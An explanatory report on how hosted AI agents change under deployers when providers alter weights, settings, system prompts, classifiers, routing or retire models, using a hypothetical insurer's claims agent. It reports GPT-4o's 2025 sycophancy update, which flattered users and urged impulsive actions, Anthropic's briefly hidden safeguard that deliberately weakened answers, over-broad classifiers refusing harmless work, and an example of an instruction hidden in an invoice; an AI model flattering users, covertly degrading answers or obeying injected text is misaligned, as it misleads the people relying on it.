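# Who controls an AI agent when the model provider can change the model

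## The parts of a hosted agent and who can change each

An AI agent is a language model joined to instructions, tools and permissions so that it can carry out a task in several steps, such as checking a bill and then paying it. Banks, hospitals, public agencies and companies run agents, and many use a model that runs on someone else's computers. Their software exchanges text with the model's provider over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The provider is the company that trains the model or serves it to others, and the deployer is the institution that runs the agent for its own purposes.

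The deployer and the model provider each control part of a hosted agent. The deployer writes the instructions and holds the money or patient records the agent works with. The provider holds the model and can alter it, restrict what customers use it for, or withdraw it. A deployer may therefore test an agent in March and find it behaving differently in April without having changed anything. How serious that is depends on which part changed. The easiest way to tell the parts apart is to follow a single task through them.

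### One claim, three trips to the provider

A hypothetical insurer uses an agent to handle small household claims. The agent reads the documents policyholders send, queries the policy database, and can approve payments of up to €500. Larger or doubtful claims go to a human claims handler. One policyholder claims €340 for a carpet ruined by a leaking washing machine and attaches a photograph and an invoice.

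The insurer's software first builds a request containing the name of a model, a few settings, the insurer's standing instructions (the prompt), a description of the available tools, and the claim with its documents. The provider's routing software then picks the model version and the machines that will handle the request. Safety classifiers, which are usually smaller models that look for forbidden content, may screen the request. The provider can also add its own instructions. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, states in its October 2025 version that OpenAI may insert system messages into the input, and that developers, its word for API customers, may not know that these messages exist or what they contain (OpenAI, 2025).

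Serving software then runs the model. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights, the large set of numbers that training produced, to compute a score for every possible next token. It picks one using a sampling rule and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Some models first write out a chain of reasoning, which OpenAI's customers see in summary or not at all.

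The model first responds to the carpet claim with a request to look up the policy. It cannot reach the database, so the insurer's software runs the query, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then requests a payment of €340. The insurer's software checks this against the €500 limit and makes the payment, and a third call to the model produces the message to the policyholder. The provider can change the model between calls, so one version may request the policy lookup and another the payment.

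### The layers

Retraining the weights is the most obvious way to change an agent, but smaller adjustments, such as changing how it samples tokens, can matter as much. The usual sampling rule makes the probability of token *i* proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the model's score for that token and *T* is a setting called temperature. If an agent decides a borderline claim by choosing between the tokens "approve", which scores 2, and "refer", which scores 1, it approves the claim 73 percent of the time at *T* = 1 and 88 percent of the time at *T* = 0.5, with the same weights.

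Reasoning settings govern how long a model works before it answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also accidentally lowered the "Extended" setting, which it restored on 4 February. The notes also describe a new default personality for a sister model, which OpenAI introduced that January through the system prompt, and a rule that moves paying users to a smaller model once they reach their usage limit. These examples all come from ChatGPT, where OpenAI runs the whole product, but a deployer on the API sets some of these things itself.

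The customer does not write everything in the prompt. In a thread active in February 2026 on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that the company injects a date into the prompt, which breaks evaluations. One complaint is weak evidence of how common this is, but an injected date would make identical requests sent on different days differ by the time they reach the model. For an insurer with filing deadlines, that date could affect what the agent does.

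Classifiers and serving software are even less visible. A stricter classifier could block a burglary claim because it describes an assault, even though the model would have handled the claim without trouble. Engineers who want to serve a model more cheaply may store its weights at lower numerical precision, which shifts the scores slightly and can change the result in a borderline case.

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), through which financial firms develop shared software and standards, lists the whole group of changes as a threat to systems built from agents. Its *Silent model version, prompt, and deployment drift* describes providers that silently retrain, re-prompt or re-architect models, or change API defaults, so that the models behave differently on the same inputs. The table gives the usual position of an insurer that buys directly from a provider, though a contract can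 improve that position.

| Layer | Who can change it | Does the deployer get notice? | Can the deployer see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Usually for a new model name, less reliably for an update under an old one | Only through different answers |
| Sampling settings | Deployer, within limits and defaults that the provider sets | Sometimes, for new defaults | Its own values, yes; defaults only if the provider documents them |
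| Reasoning settings | Deployer and provider, in the same way | Sometimes | Partly, through response times and token counts |
| Provider-side instructions | Provider | Often not | Only through different answers |
| Safety classifiers | Provider | Rarely in detail | A blocked request shows; the threshold does not |
| Routing | Provider | Varies by product | Sometimes, if the response names the model that answered |
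| Serving software | Provider | Rarely | Only through speed, errors or different answers |
| Prompt | Deployer | Its own decision | Yes |
| Tools | Deployer; provider for tools that it hosts | For hosted tools, sometimes | Fully for its own tools |
| Data | Deployer; claimants supply the documents | Its own decision, apart from what claimants send | Yes |
| Permissions | Deployer | Its own decision | Yes |

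The deployer's control of the lower rows is less secure than it looks, because providers have begun to offer tools and data as well as models. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of OpenAI's announcements, includes one from 24 November 2026 on healthcare configurations for the API, which can search a dedicated index of medical evidence. A hospital that uses this has handed the provider control of part of its data layer. Deployers also break their own agents. An insurer that rewrites its prompt in a hurry can do as much damage as a new set of weights.

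### Names and supply routes

The insurer's exposure to such changes depends on the model name in its request. A snapshot, such as "model-x-2026-03-01", is a dated version of a model that the provider says it will not retrain or replace under that name. An alias, such as "model-x", is a general name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot at any time. Requesting a specific snapshot, which engineers call pinning, gives the insurer that version until the provider retires it.

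Model providers label versions with dates, while ordinary software has version numbers that warn of breaking changes. *AI Model APIs Are Software Dependencies You Can't See, Pin, or Track*, a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, explains the difference convincingly. The maker of a tax calculator can list what a new version breaks because the function's inputs and outputs are fixed in advance. Nobody can write that list for a language model, because an update that improves mathematics but weakens creative writing is better for some customers and worse for others. A date shows only that the model has changed, so customers have to find out for themselves what is different.

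A model's name does not always show whether the version behind it is fixed. The API names that OpenAI introduced in November 2026, such as gpt-6.2-astra, carry no date, so customers have to check elsewhere whether they stay fixed. One name can also cover two versions at once. On 29 October 2026, according to the notes that Releasebot collects, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, but did not change the main GPT-6 on the Plus and Pro plans. In May, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to improve "response style and quality", but it did not say which layer it had changed.

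The provider's promise about a pinned snapshot covers only the model, so the classifiers, routing and serving software around it can still change.

In the simplest case, the insurer buys the model directly from the provider and receives whatever notices the provider sends. It may instead use a cloud platform such as Microsoft's or Amazon's, which hosts models from several companies alongside the insurer's other systems. The platform can add its own filters, release new versions on different days from the provider and set its own dates for retiring old ones, so the insurer has to watch both companies.

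The insurer can see the least on the third route, where it buys claims software from a vendor whose product calls the provider. The vendor controls the prompt, the settings and the choice of model, and it receives the provider's notices. If the agent begins to refuse claims that it used to pay, the insurer may be unable to tell whether the provider changed the model or the vendor switched to a cheaper one. Even a single provider treats its routes differently. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but left it available through the API.

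### Whose instructions come first

Providers also train the model to follow a ranking when instructions conflict. In OpenAI's 2025 text, root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Next come system rules, which only OpenAI can supply, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines that even a hint from context can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority of their own.

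OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the current text with the previous one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports OpenAI's summary of that chain, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

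The 2025 text also describes how the model should apply the ranking. The model should gather all the instructions, then discard those that conflict with a higher one, have been replaced by a later one of the same rank, or look like mistakes. In the carpet case, the insurer is the developer and the policyholder is the user. If she writes that the agent should skip the check on her policy, the agent should follow the insurer's prompt instead. If somebody has hidden the words "approve this payment" in the invoice, the agent should not treat them as an instruction, because they arrive as quoted material. If the insurer's prompt tells the agent to send her private details to outsiders, a root rule should prevent that. Mowshowitz notes that the current text emphasizes private information and breaches of law more than before as reasons for root rules.

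Hard prohibitions will rarely affect an honest insurer, so the defaults matter more from day to day. OpenAI says it has a fairly small set of rules that customers cannot override and a larger set of defaults that they can. A default applies where the deployer has written nothing. One default in the current text is directly relevant to the claims agent. An agent that pays invoices automatically should ask first when the bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report. An insurer whose prompt doesn't mention bank details has in effect left that decision to OpenAI, probably without noticing, but can take it back by adding a sentence to the prompt. According to the same report, preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank.

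The insurer's place in this order depends on how it gets the model. If it uses a vendor's product built on the model, the vendor is the developer, and an insurer's employee who types into that product ranks as a user.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reaches a similar order by a different method. *Claude's Constitution* is a long description of the values and behaviour that the company wants from Claude. Anthropic uses it directly in training, and it takes precedence over the company's other guidance. It covers the mainline models on general release, though some specialised models do not fully fit it. It names three "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and users. According to an unofficial web edition, Anthropic has the highest level of authority, which it exercises through its official decision-making processes. In a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein,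 Frazier and Askell (2026), the last of whom leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, treat the arrangement as a hierarchy of Anthropic, operators and users.

Anthropic's ranking is less mechanical than OpenAI's. Anthropic sets a few hard constraints and otherwise prefers to explain its reasons and have the model weigh them, as one would trust an experienced professional to do. This may serve the insurer better in unforeseen cases, but it also makes it harder to predict from the text alone what Claude will do with a particular claim.

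A deployer cannot read everything that ranks above its own prompt in either case. The legal scholar Yuval Shany credits Anthropic with being candid that its own interests take precedence over those of operators and users. But he objects, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that the constitution's section on the company's more specific guidelines is brief and abstract, and that it is unclear where these guidelines come from or how they rank among themselves. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its public Model Spec may leave out details.

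Both companies train their models to follow the order of authority, but they also admit that the models do not always behave as the documents describe. By contrast, the insurer's payment software enforces the €500 limit whatever the model writes.

### Deciding, predicting and stopping

"Control" over such an agent can mean deciding what it does, predicting what it will do, or being able to stop it, and the insurer's position is different for each.

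The operator chooses the agent's task, tools and criteria for payment within the provider's limits, and it has complete control over the agent's permissions. If those permissions don't allow a €600 payment, the agent can't make one, even if the provider trains the model to favour generous settlements.

Prediction is weaker. Even if nobody changed anything, sampling could lead the agent to decide the same claim differently on different days. Through testing, the insurer can learn roughly what share of similar claims the agent approves, but that rate holds only while the layers stay as they were during the test. The provider can't predict the agent's decisions much better. It knows what it changed, but it has not seen the insurer's claims or the insurer's standard for a correct decision. So it can release, in good faith, a model that is better on average but worse at handling claims for leaking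 washing machines.

The insurer can stop the agent within minutes, without anyone's permission, by revoking its access to the payment system. Mowshowitz welcomes a section in OpenAI's current text under which the model should support human attempts to correct it or shut it down. But the provider can also stop the agent, by refusing the insurer's requests, and the insurer has no power to keep it running. Stopping the agent also doesn't recover money it has already paid. And if the insurer has let most of its claims handlers go, it may hesitate to stop the agent because it would have too few people to read the claims that keep arriving.

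## Changes made behind an unchanged model name

The insurer's obvious precaution against changes after testing is to pin a snapshot. How much this protects it depends first on what it has bought. If the insurer uses the API directly, it writes every request itself and can specify a snapshot. In a finished product, such as the ChatGPT app or Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, the provider also writes instructions, chooses the default settings and often chooses the version. All of these can change while the model name on the customer's screen stays the same.

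### Names that move and names that stay

On 13 January 2026 OpenAI pointed the aliases gpt-realtime-mini and gpt-audio-mini, which serve voice applications, at snapshots dated 15 December 2025. From then on, customers who called either name got different weights without changing their code. Pinning a dated snapshot prevents this kind of change completely, and according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers who preferred the older versions could still request them by their October dates. Another alias, chat-latest, follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it on 5 May 2026, had replaced the model behind it five times by 24 November, and recommends other models for production use. A deployer using an alias would probably see an abrupt change on the day it moved, in the length or tone of the answers or in the decisions themselves.

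Developers can pin a model only if the provider offers a snapshot of it, and sometimes the provider doesn't. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users asked for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest. One of them had found after much trial and error that this model suited their task better than gpt-5, but could not pin it.

As with OpenAI's undated names, customers can't tell from an undated Anthropic name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, while claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind a name of the newer kind, but it acknowledges that updates to the router, classifiers and sampling logic occasionally change the model's behaviour slightly. It advises customers who notice an unexpected difference under a stable name to suspect an infrastructure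 update first.

Software on the customer's own computer can also undo a pin. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the manual page for choosing models in Claude Code, says this happened to some users who connected directly to Anthropic and had the exact name claude-fable-5 in their personal settings. The first time they ran version 2.1.257 or later, the tool replaced that name with the alias "fable", which leads to the newer Fable 5.1, and displayed "(auto-updated)" once. It didn't change names in project settings or centrally managed settings, so an institution can protect a pin by putting it there. The model behind an alias also depends on the supplier. In autumn 2026, "opus" meant Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's API and Opus 4.6 through Microsoft Foundry.

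### GPT-4o, April 2025

People who use ChatGPT can't pin a snapshot. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it there over the next year without changing its name. One update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

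OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes rated more agreeable answers higher.

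The tests before launch missed the problem. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

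OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took roughly three days to recognise the fault and five to remove it. It did not say what share of traffic was affected, but the rollout was complete and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

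Developers on the API could choose whether to receive model changes automatically, a choice ChatGPT users lacked. They opted in by using the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI had offered since August 2024 and designed to follow ChatGPT's current model. OpenAI also sold dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, that developers could use instead.

OpenAI made the repair using the same power that had caused the trouble. It could change the instructions for everyone overnight and then swap the weights, without waiting for customers to act. That speed matters a great deal if a model is encouraging people in a crisis to act on impulse. A deployer that has pinned a faulty snapshot keeps the fault until it decides to switch.

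### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in six weeks without altering the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the date and cause of each.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort the model, Opus 4.6, sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Medium was much faster and only slightly worse in Anthropic's tests, and it let customers do more within their usage limits. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog inside the product, so users had more notice of it than of the other changes. They soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, yet most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on 7 April.

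Anthropic meant the change of 26 March to save money and time. A provider can keep a processed copy of a conversation, called a cache, to avoid processing the whole text again at every turn, and it deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. When a user resumed a session after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to make the restart cheaper. Because of a bug, the tool cleared it again at every later turn. The agent carried on editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen to do so, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also prevented the tool from reusing the cache, which probably explains why some customers used up their limits faster than they expected.

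The change had passed all of Anthropic's reviews and automated tests. Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from staff, who took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

On 16 April Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. In one of the broader tests run during the investigation, the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3 percent, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

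Anthropic didn't publish what share of traffic any of the three changes affected. It began looking into complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different customers at different times, so the tool just seemed from the outside to have become unreliable.

Pinning Opus 4.6 would have prevented none of these problems, because the model hadn't changed. Explicitly choosing high effort would have avoided only the first. Anthropic says the API was unaffected, and deployers that wrote their own software around it avoided the changes. But the changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit customers use to build their own agents. If an insurer builds a claims agent with that toolkit, part of the agent's behaviour comes from code that Anthropic updates, even though the insurer might reasonably think of the agent as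 its own software.

Defaults can change in the bare API too. On 29 May 2026, OpenAI began keeping cached prompts for up to 24 hours by default, instead of only in memory, for customers without a zero-data-retention arrangement. This doesn't affect the model's answers, but a hospital would want to know how long its prompts are kept. On 30 October, OpenAI made a test version of its hosted-agent service compress long conversations in the background by default, which may use more tokens. Deployers can guard against such changes by stating every setting in the request, as long as the model accepts the setting. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, doesn't accept a custom temperature.

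### Compressed weights and faulty servers

A provider that stores a model's weights in 8 bits each instead of 16 halves the memory they need, so the same machines can serve more customers. The claims agent in the earlier example approved 73 percent of borderline claims. If the rounding narrowed the gap between the agent's scores for "approve" and "refer" from 1 to 0.8, it would approve 69 percent. No single answer would look wrong, but among 1,000 such claims, about 40 fewer people would be paid without a referral.

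Customers often suspect providers of serving a compressed copy of a model when demand is high, but the providers' statements suggest otherwise. In a notice that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes, Anthropic denied ever intentionally lowering quality because of demand. On 3 February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster for API customers and stated that the weights were unchanged. A promise to keep the weights fixed ought to rule out a compressed copy as well, so pinning should help, but the customer has to trust the provider to keep that promise.

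Faults in the serving software are much better documented, and pinning does not prevent them. Three such faults overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it distributed requests across its servers, which exposed more traffic to the fault. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests (InfoQ 2025, citing Anthropic's account).

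A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips caused the second fault. It corrupted some output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 between 25 August and 2 September. The third came from a dormant bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for those chips. It disrupted the step that selects the highest-scoring tokens before the model samples one, and affected the small model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

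By 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the problems and announced fixes. It then found that the compiler fault had also affected Opus 3. In its running log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic reported on 12 September that it had identified the root causes and on 17 September declared the matter resolved. FAUN.dev, a news site for developers, dates the last routing fix on Amazon's cloud platform to 18 September.

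A deployer's exposure to the faults depended heavily on where it bought the model. On Google's cloud platform, the misrouting affected less than 0.0004 percent of requests. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google to get enough capacity, and each kind needs its own software. The same model name therefore covers several systems that are supposed to give equally good answers, but for some weeks the quality of their answers differed. Customers' reports contradicted one another, which made the faults harder to trace.

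Fixing a bug in a model can invalidate earlier tests of it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 with a bug in the way they encoded images, and fixed it three days later without changing the models' names. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An insurer that had spent those three days measuring how well GPT-6 Sol judged photographs of wet carpets would have had to repeat its tests.

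### Classifiers and the fallback from Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with broad classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. This fallback existed from the release, but its frequency changed on 1 July, when Fable 5 came back after a suspension of almost three weeks.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the original safeguards. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a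 news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days users complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

Five weeks later Anthropic loosened the biology classifier. It rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. By then, requests that triggered a fallback went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the classifier started out broad because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. That is a fair argument, and most customers gained from the earlier release. But a hospital that tested Fable 5 on clinical questions in July had a noticeably different system under the same name in August.

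On the bare API, the fallback is off by default, so the customer gets a refusal unless they have asked Anthropic to substitute another model. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that this refusal arrives as a successful response with a code marking it as a refusal, and often with no text. Software that checks only whether the request succeeded may treat this as an answer, and a claims agent could stop halfway through a claim without raising an error. Pinning therefore prevents a switch to Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 may still refuse.

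A customer that wants an answer despite a refusal can list up to three fallback models, and the response includes the name of the model that produced it. To avoid paying for repeated refusals, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. One model can therefore start handling a claim and another finish it, and the second may respond differently to the insurer's prompt.

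The model can be switched even if the insurer's staff type nothing suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. Suppose a policyholder claims for a laptop ruined by malware and attaches a technician's report on how the malware worked. That report could trigger the cybersecurity classifier, while the carpet claim would not.

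Flagged cases are therefore not a random sample, and average test scores barely reflect the errors on them. If a share *f* of claims goes to the fallback model, the agent's overall error rate is (1 − *f*) × *e*₁ + *f* × *e*₂, where *e*₁ is the first model's error rate on the claims it keeps and *e*₂ is the second model's on the claims it receives. Suppose 1 percent of claims go to Opus 4.8, which gets 6 percent of them wrong, while Fable 5 gets 2 percent of the rest wrong. The overall error rate is 2.04 percent, almost the same as Fable 5's, but errors are three times as common for people with malware claims as for everyone else.

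An agent tested only on Fable 5 has therefore not been tested on the cases that another model will handle. The settings can widen this gap. When Claude Code falls back from Opus 5.5, which has a similar arrangement, to Opus 4.8, it normally keeps the reasoning effort of the original request, so Opus 4.8 may run at medium effort even though its default is high. Some testers have begun to test the models together. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets users of its Inspect testing software name fallback models for a test. *Behold Mythos!*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 at the top of its index, it tested the model together with its fallback. The pair scored four points more than Opus 4.8 alone.

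OpenAI has used a similar arrangement in Codex, its coding agent. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes monitors that reroute a whole request to GPT-5.2, which is weaker at cybersecurity, when they detect suspicious activity. The user sees a notice, and the logs record which model was used. After repeated flags, OpenAI may reroute everything the account sends, so one engineer's security work could change the model for unrelated tasks on the same account. The notice may not always have appeared. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user reports that Codex suddenly slowed down one afternoon in February. The user had to turn on detailed logs to find out that GPT-5.2 was answering.

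Logs of that kind would not have shown one of Fable 5's original safeguards. When a request concerned the development of cutting-edge AI models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. The company disclosed the safeguard in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy the next day.

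*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, so Anthropic has to make it robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, catches fewer innocent requests and is ready sooner. An insurer would rarely have met this limit, but a deployer that did would have seen only worse answers under the expected model name. Anthropic said that flagged requests would from then on fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for the refusal.

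## Model retirement and what a forced migration breaks

Pinning a snapshot protects a deployer only until the provider retires it. When OpenAI moved the gpt-realtime-mini alias to a newer snapshot in January 2026, customers who stayed on the October 2025 snapshot gained only about six months. OpenAI announced that snapshot's retirement in April and shut it down on 23 July, according to its *Deprecations* page.

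Once a provider retires a model, requests for it either fail or go to another model. The deployer has to move its agent to a new model by the date the provider sets, even if the new model does the job worse.

### Notice periods

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. When Microsoft launches a model on its Foundry platform, it sets a retirement date, normally 18 months later, and it reminds customers at least 60 days before that date.

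Google sells its Gemini models through two services and doesn't commit to a fixed notice period in either. Under Google Cloud's *Model versions*, a model gets a retirement date once the next stable version is out. For the separate Gemini API, Google promises "advance notice" of exact dates but doesn't specify how much, according to a documentation passage that developers quoted in a forum thread with mijoharas. The table gives Microsoft's and Google Cloud's terms as of May 2026.

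| Service | Minimum notice | Exceptions | After retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models | Less if safety or compliance requires it; preview models may get as little as 2 weeks | Requests fail |
| Anthropic API | 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude set their own dates | Requests fail |
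| Google, Gemini API | Advance notice of unstated length | Some withdrawals took effect on the day of the announcement | Requests often go to a newer model |
| Google Cloud | No stated minimum | New access ends a month before retirement | Requests typically fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | 60 days' reminder of a date normally set 18 months after launch | 30 days for preview models; less for security or compliance problems; some partners' models last only 12 months | Standard deployments switch to a newer model unless the customer has opted out |

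The contract determines whether a customer could hold a provider to any of these periods. Some customers can plan further ahead than the periods suggest. Anthropic gives each current model an earliest possible retirement date, usually a year after release, so a deployer that adopted Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 knows it can keep the model until November 2027. After that, it can count on only two months' warning. Anthropic gave more than six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for each of the five rounds of retirements it announced in 2026.

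Google gave the shortest notice in autumn 2026. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August at an introductory price meant to last until the end of the year. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began rerouting requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with no earlier warning in its change log. On 18 September Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, but said the models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice". It gave that notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began rerouting their requests on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Also on 1 December, Google announced that it would reroute requests for Gemini 4 Argon from 15 December. It had introduced Argon as its most capable model on 13 October.

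These dates apply to the Gemini API. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show that Google Cloud still supported Gemini 3.7 Flash on 16 November, more than five weeks after the API stopped serving it. But buying through a cloud platform doesn't always give customers more time. Microsoft moved standard deployments off the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, while OpenAI's own API will serve it until January 2027.

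### The shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its API would stop serving GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on 14 January 2027. Two weeks later someone complained on the OpenAI Developer Forum that this was happening "without required notice".

The complaint is correct on the dates. OpenAI gave three months' notice, but it promises six for generally available models and had already made that promise by August. It may shorten the period for safety or compliance reasons, but it hasn't given such a reason for these models. Three months would also have been enough if the models counted as specialised variants, but OpenAI's examples of those are chat, Codex and deep-research versions, and GPT-4.1 is none of these.

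The January date also departs from OpenAI's usual practice. OpenAI gave six months' notice for the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o and, on 1 October, for GPT-5.3-Codex, for which it had promised only three. In some cases OpenAI keeps a model available on dedicated capacity after its shutdown, and a deployer that can't move in time may be able to buy this capacity.

### On the retirement date

An error stops an agent at once, so somebody notices. Automatic rerouting keeps the agent processing claims, but on a model the insurer may never have tested. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose between these outcomes. They can have the model upgraded whenever a new default appears, only when the current version expires, or never, in which case the deployment stops working when that version expires. Customers who reserve capacity have to migrate by hand.

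In March 2026, Microsoft switched standard deployments of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which had not previously been available as a standard deployment in any region. Microsoft says customers can normally try a replacement on its global service about 90 days before a retirement. But a hospital that must process patient data within one region could not have tested GPT-5.1 with real records on a standard deployment before the switch.

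A request can also break when the new model no longer accepts its settings. Google's switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash removes the sampling settings, replaces the reasoning control and checks tool calls more strictly. The newest version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets a temperature. The claims agent described earlier approved 88 percent of borderline claims at a temperature of 0.5 and 73 percent at 1. If its new model behaves as if the temperature were 1 and accepts no other value, the insurer has to recover the old approval rate by rewording the prompt, which is much less precise.

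The recommended successor may not last long either. OpenAI told users of chatgpt-4o-latest to move to gpt-5.1-chat-latest by 17 February 2026, then shut that model down on 23 July. In August it recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead, but the deadline for leaving GPT-5 was still 11 December. A deployer that started testing in the summer had tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before a retirement because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers need it. That's reasonable, but it gives customers less time to test the right model.

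### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples. An insurer might use several thousand past claims to teach a model what it counts as accidental damage. This training adjusts the weights of one model, and the adjustments don't work on a model with different weights. When the provider retires the model, the insurer can reuse its examples, but it has to train and test again.

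OpenAI retires fine-tuned models on the same date as their base model, and customers may be unable to train a successor there. OpenAI has been closing self-service fine-tuning in stages since May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers can't start new training. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer listed the chat models that would remain after the shutdowns known in July. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions were marked as open to fine-tuning, and OpenAI has since scheduled all of them for the January shutdown. An insurer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would therefore lose the ability to train a replacement at OpenAI eight days before it lost the model.

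OpenAI used to be more lenient, according to the same developer. When it withdrew the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, the developer said, it exempted customers' fine-tuned versions and scheduled their shutdown for October 2026. Another user in the thread urged OpenAI to spare the fine-tuned models that many customers had spent a disproportionate amount of time adjusting. A third said they would rather move to another company's models than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

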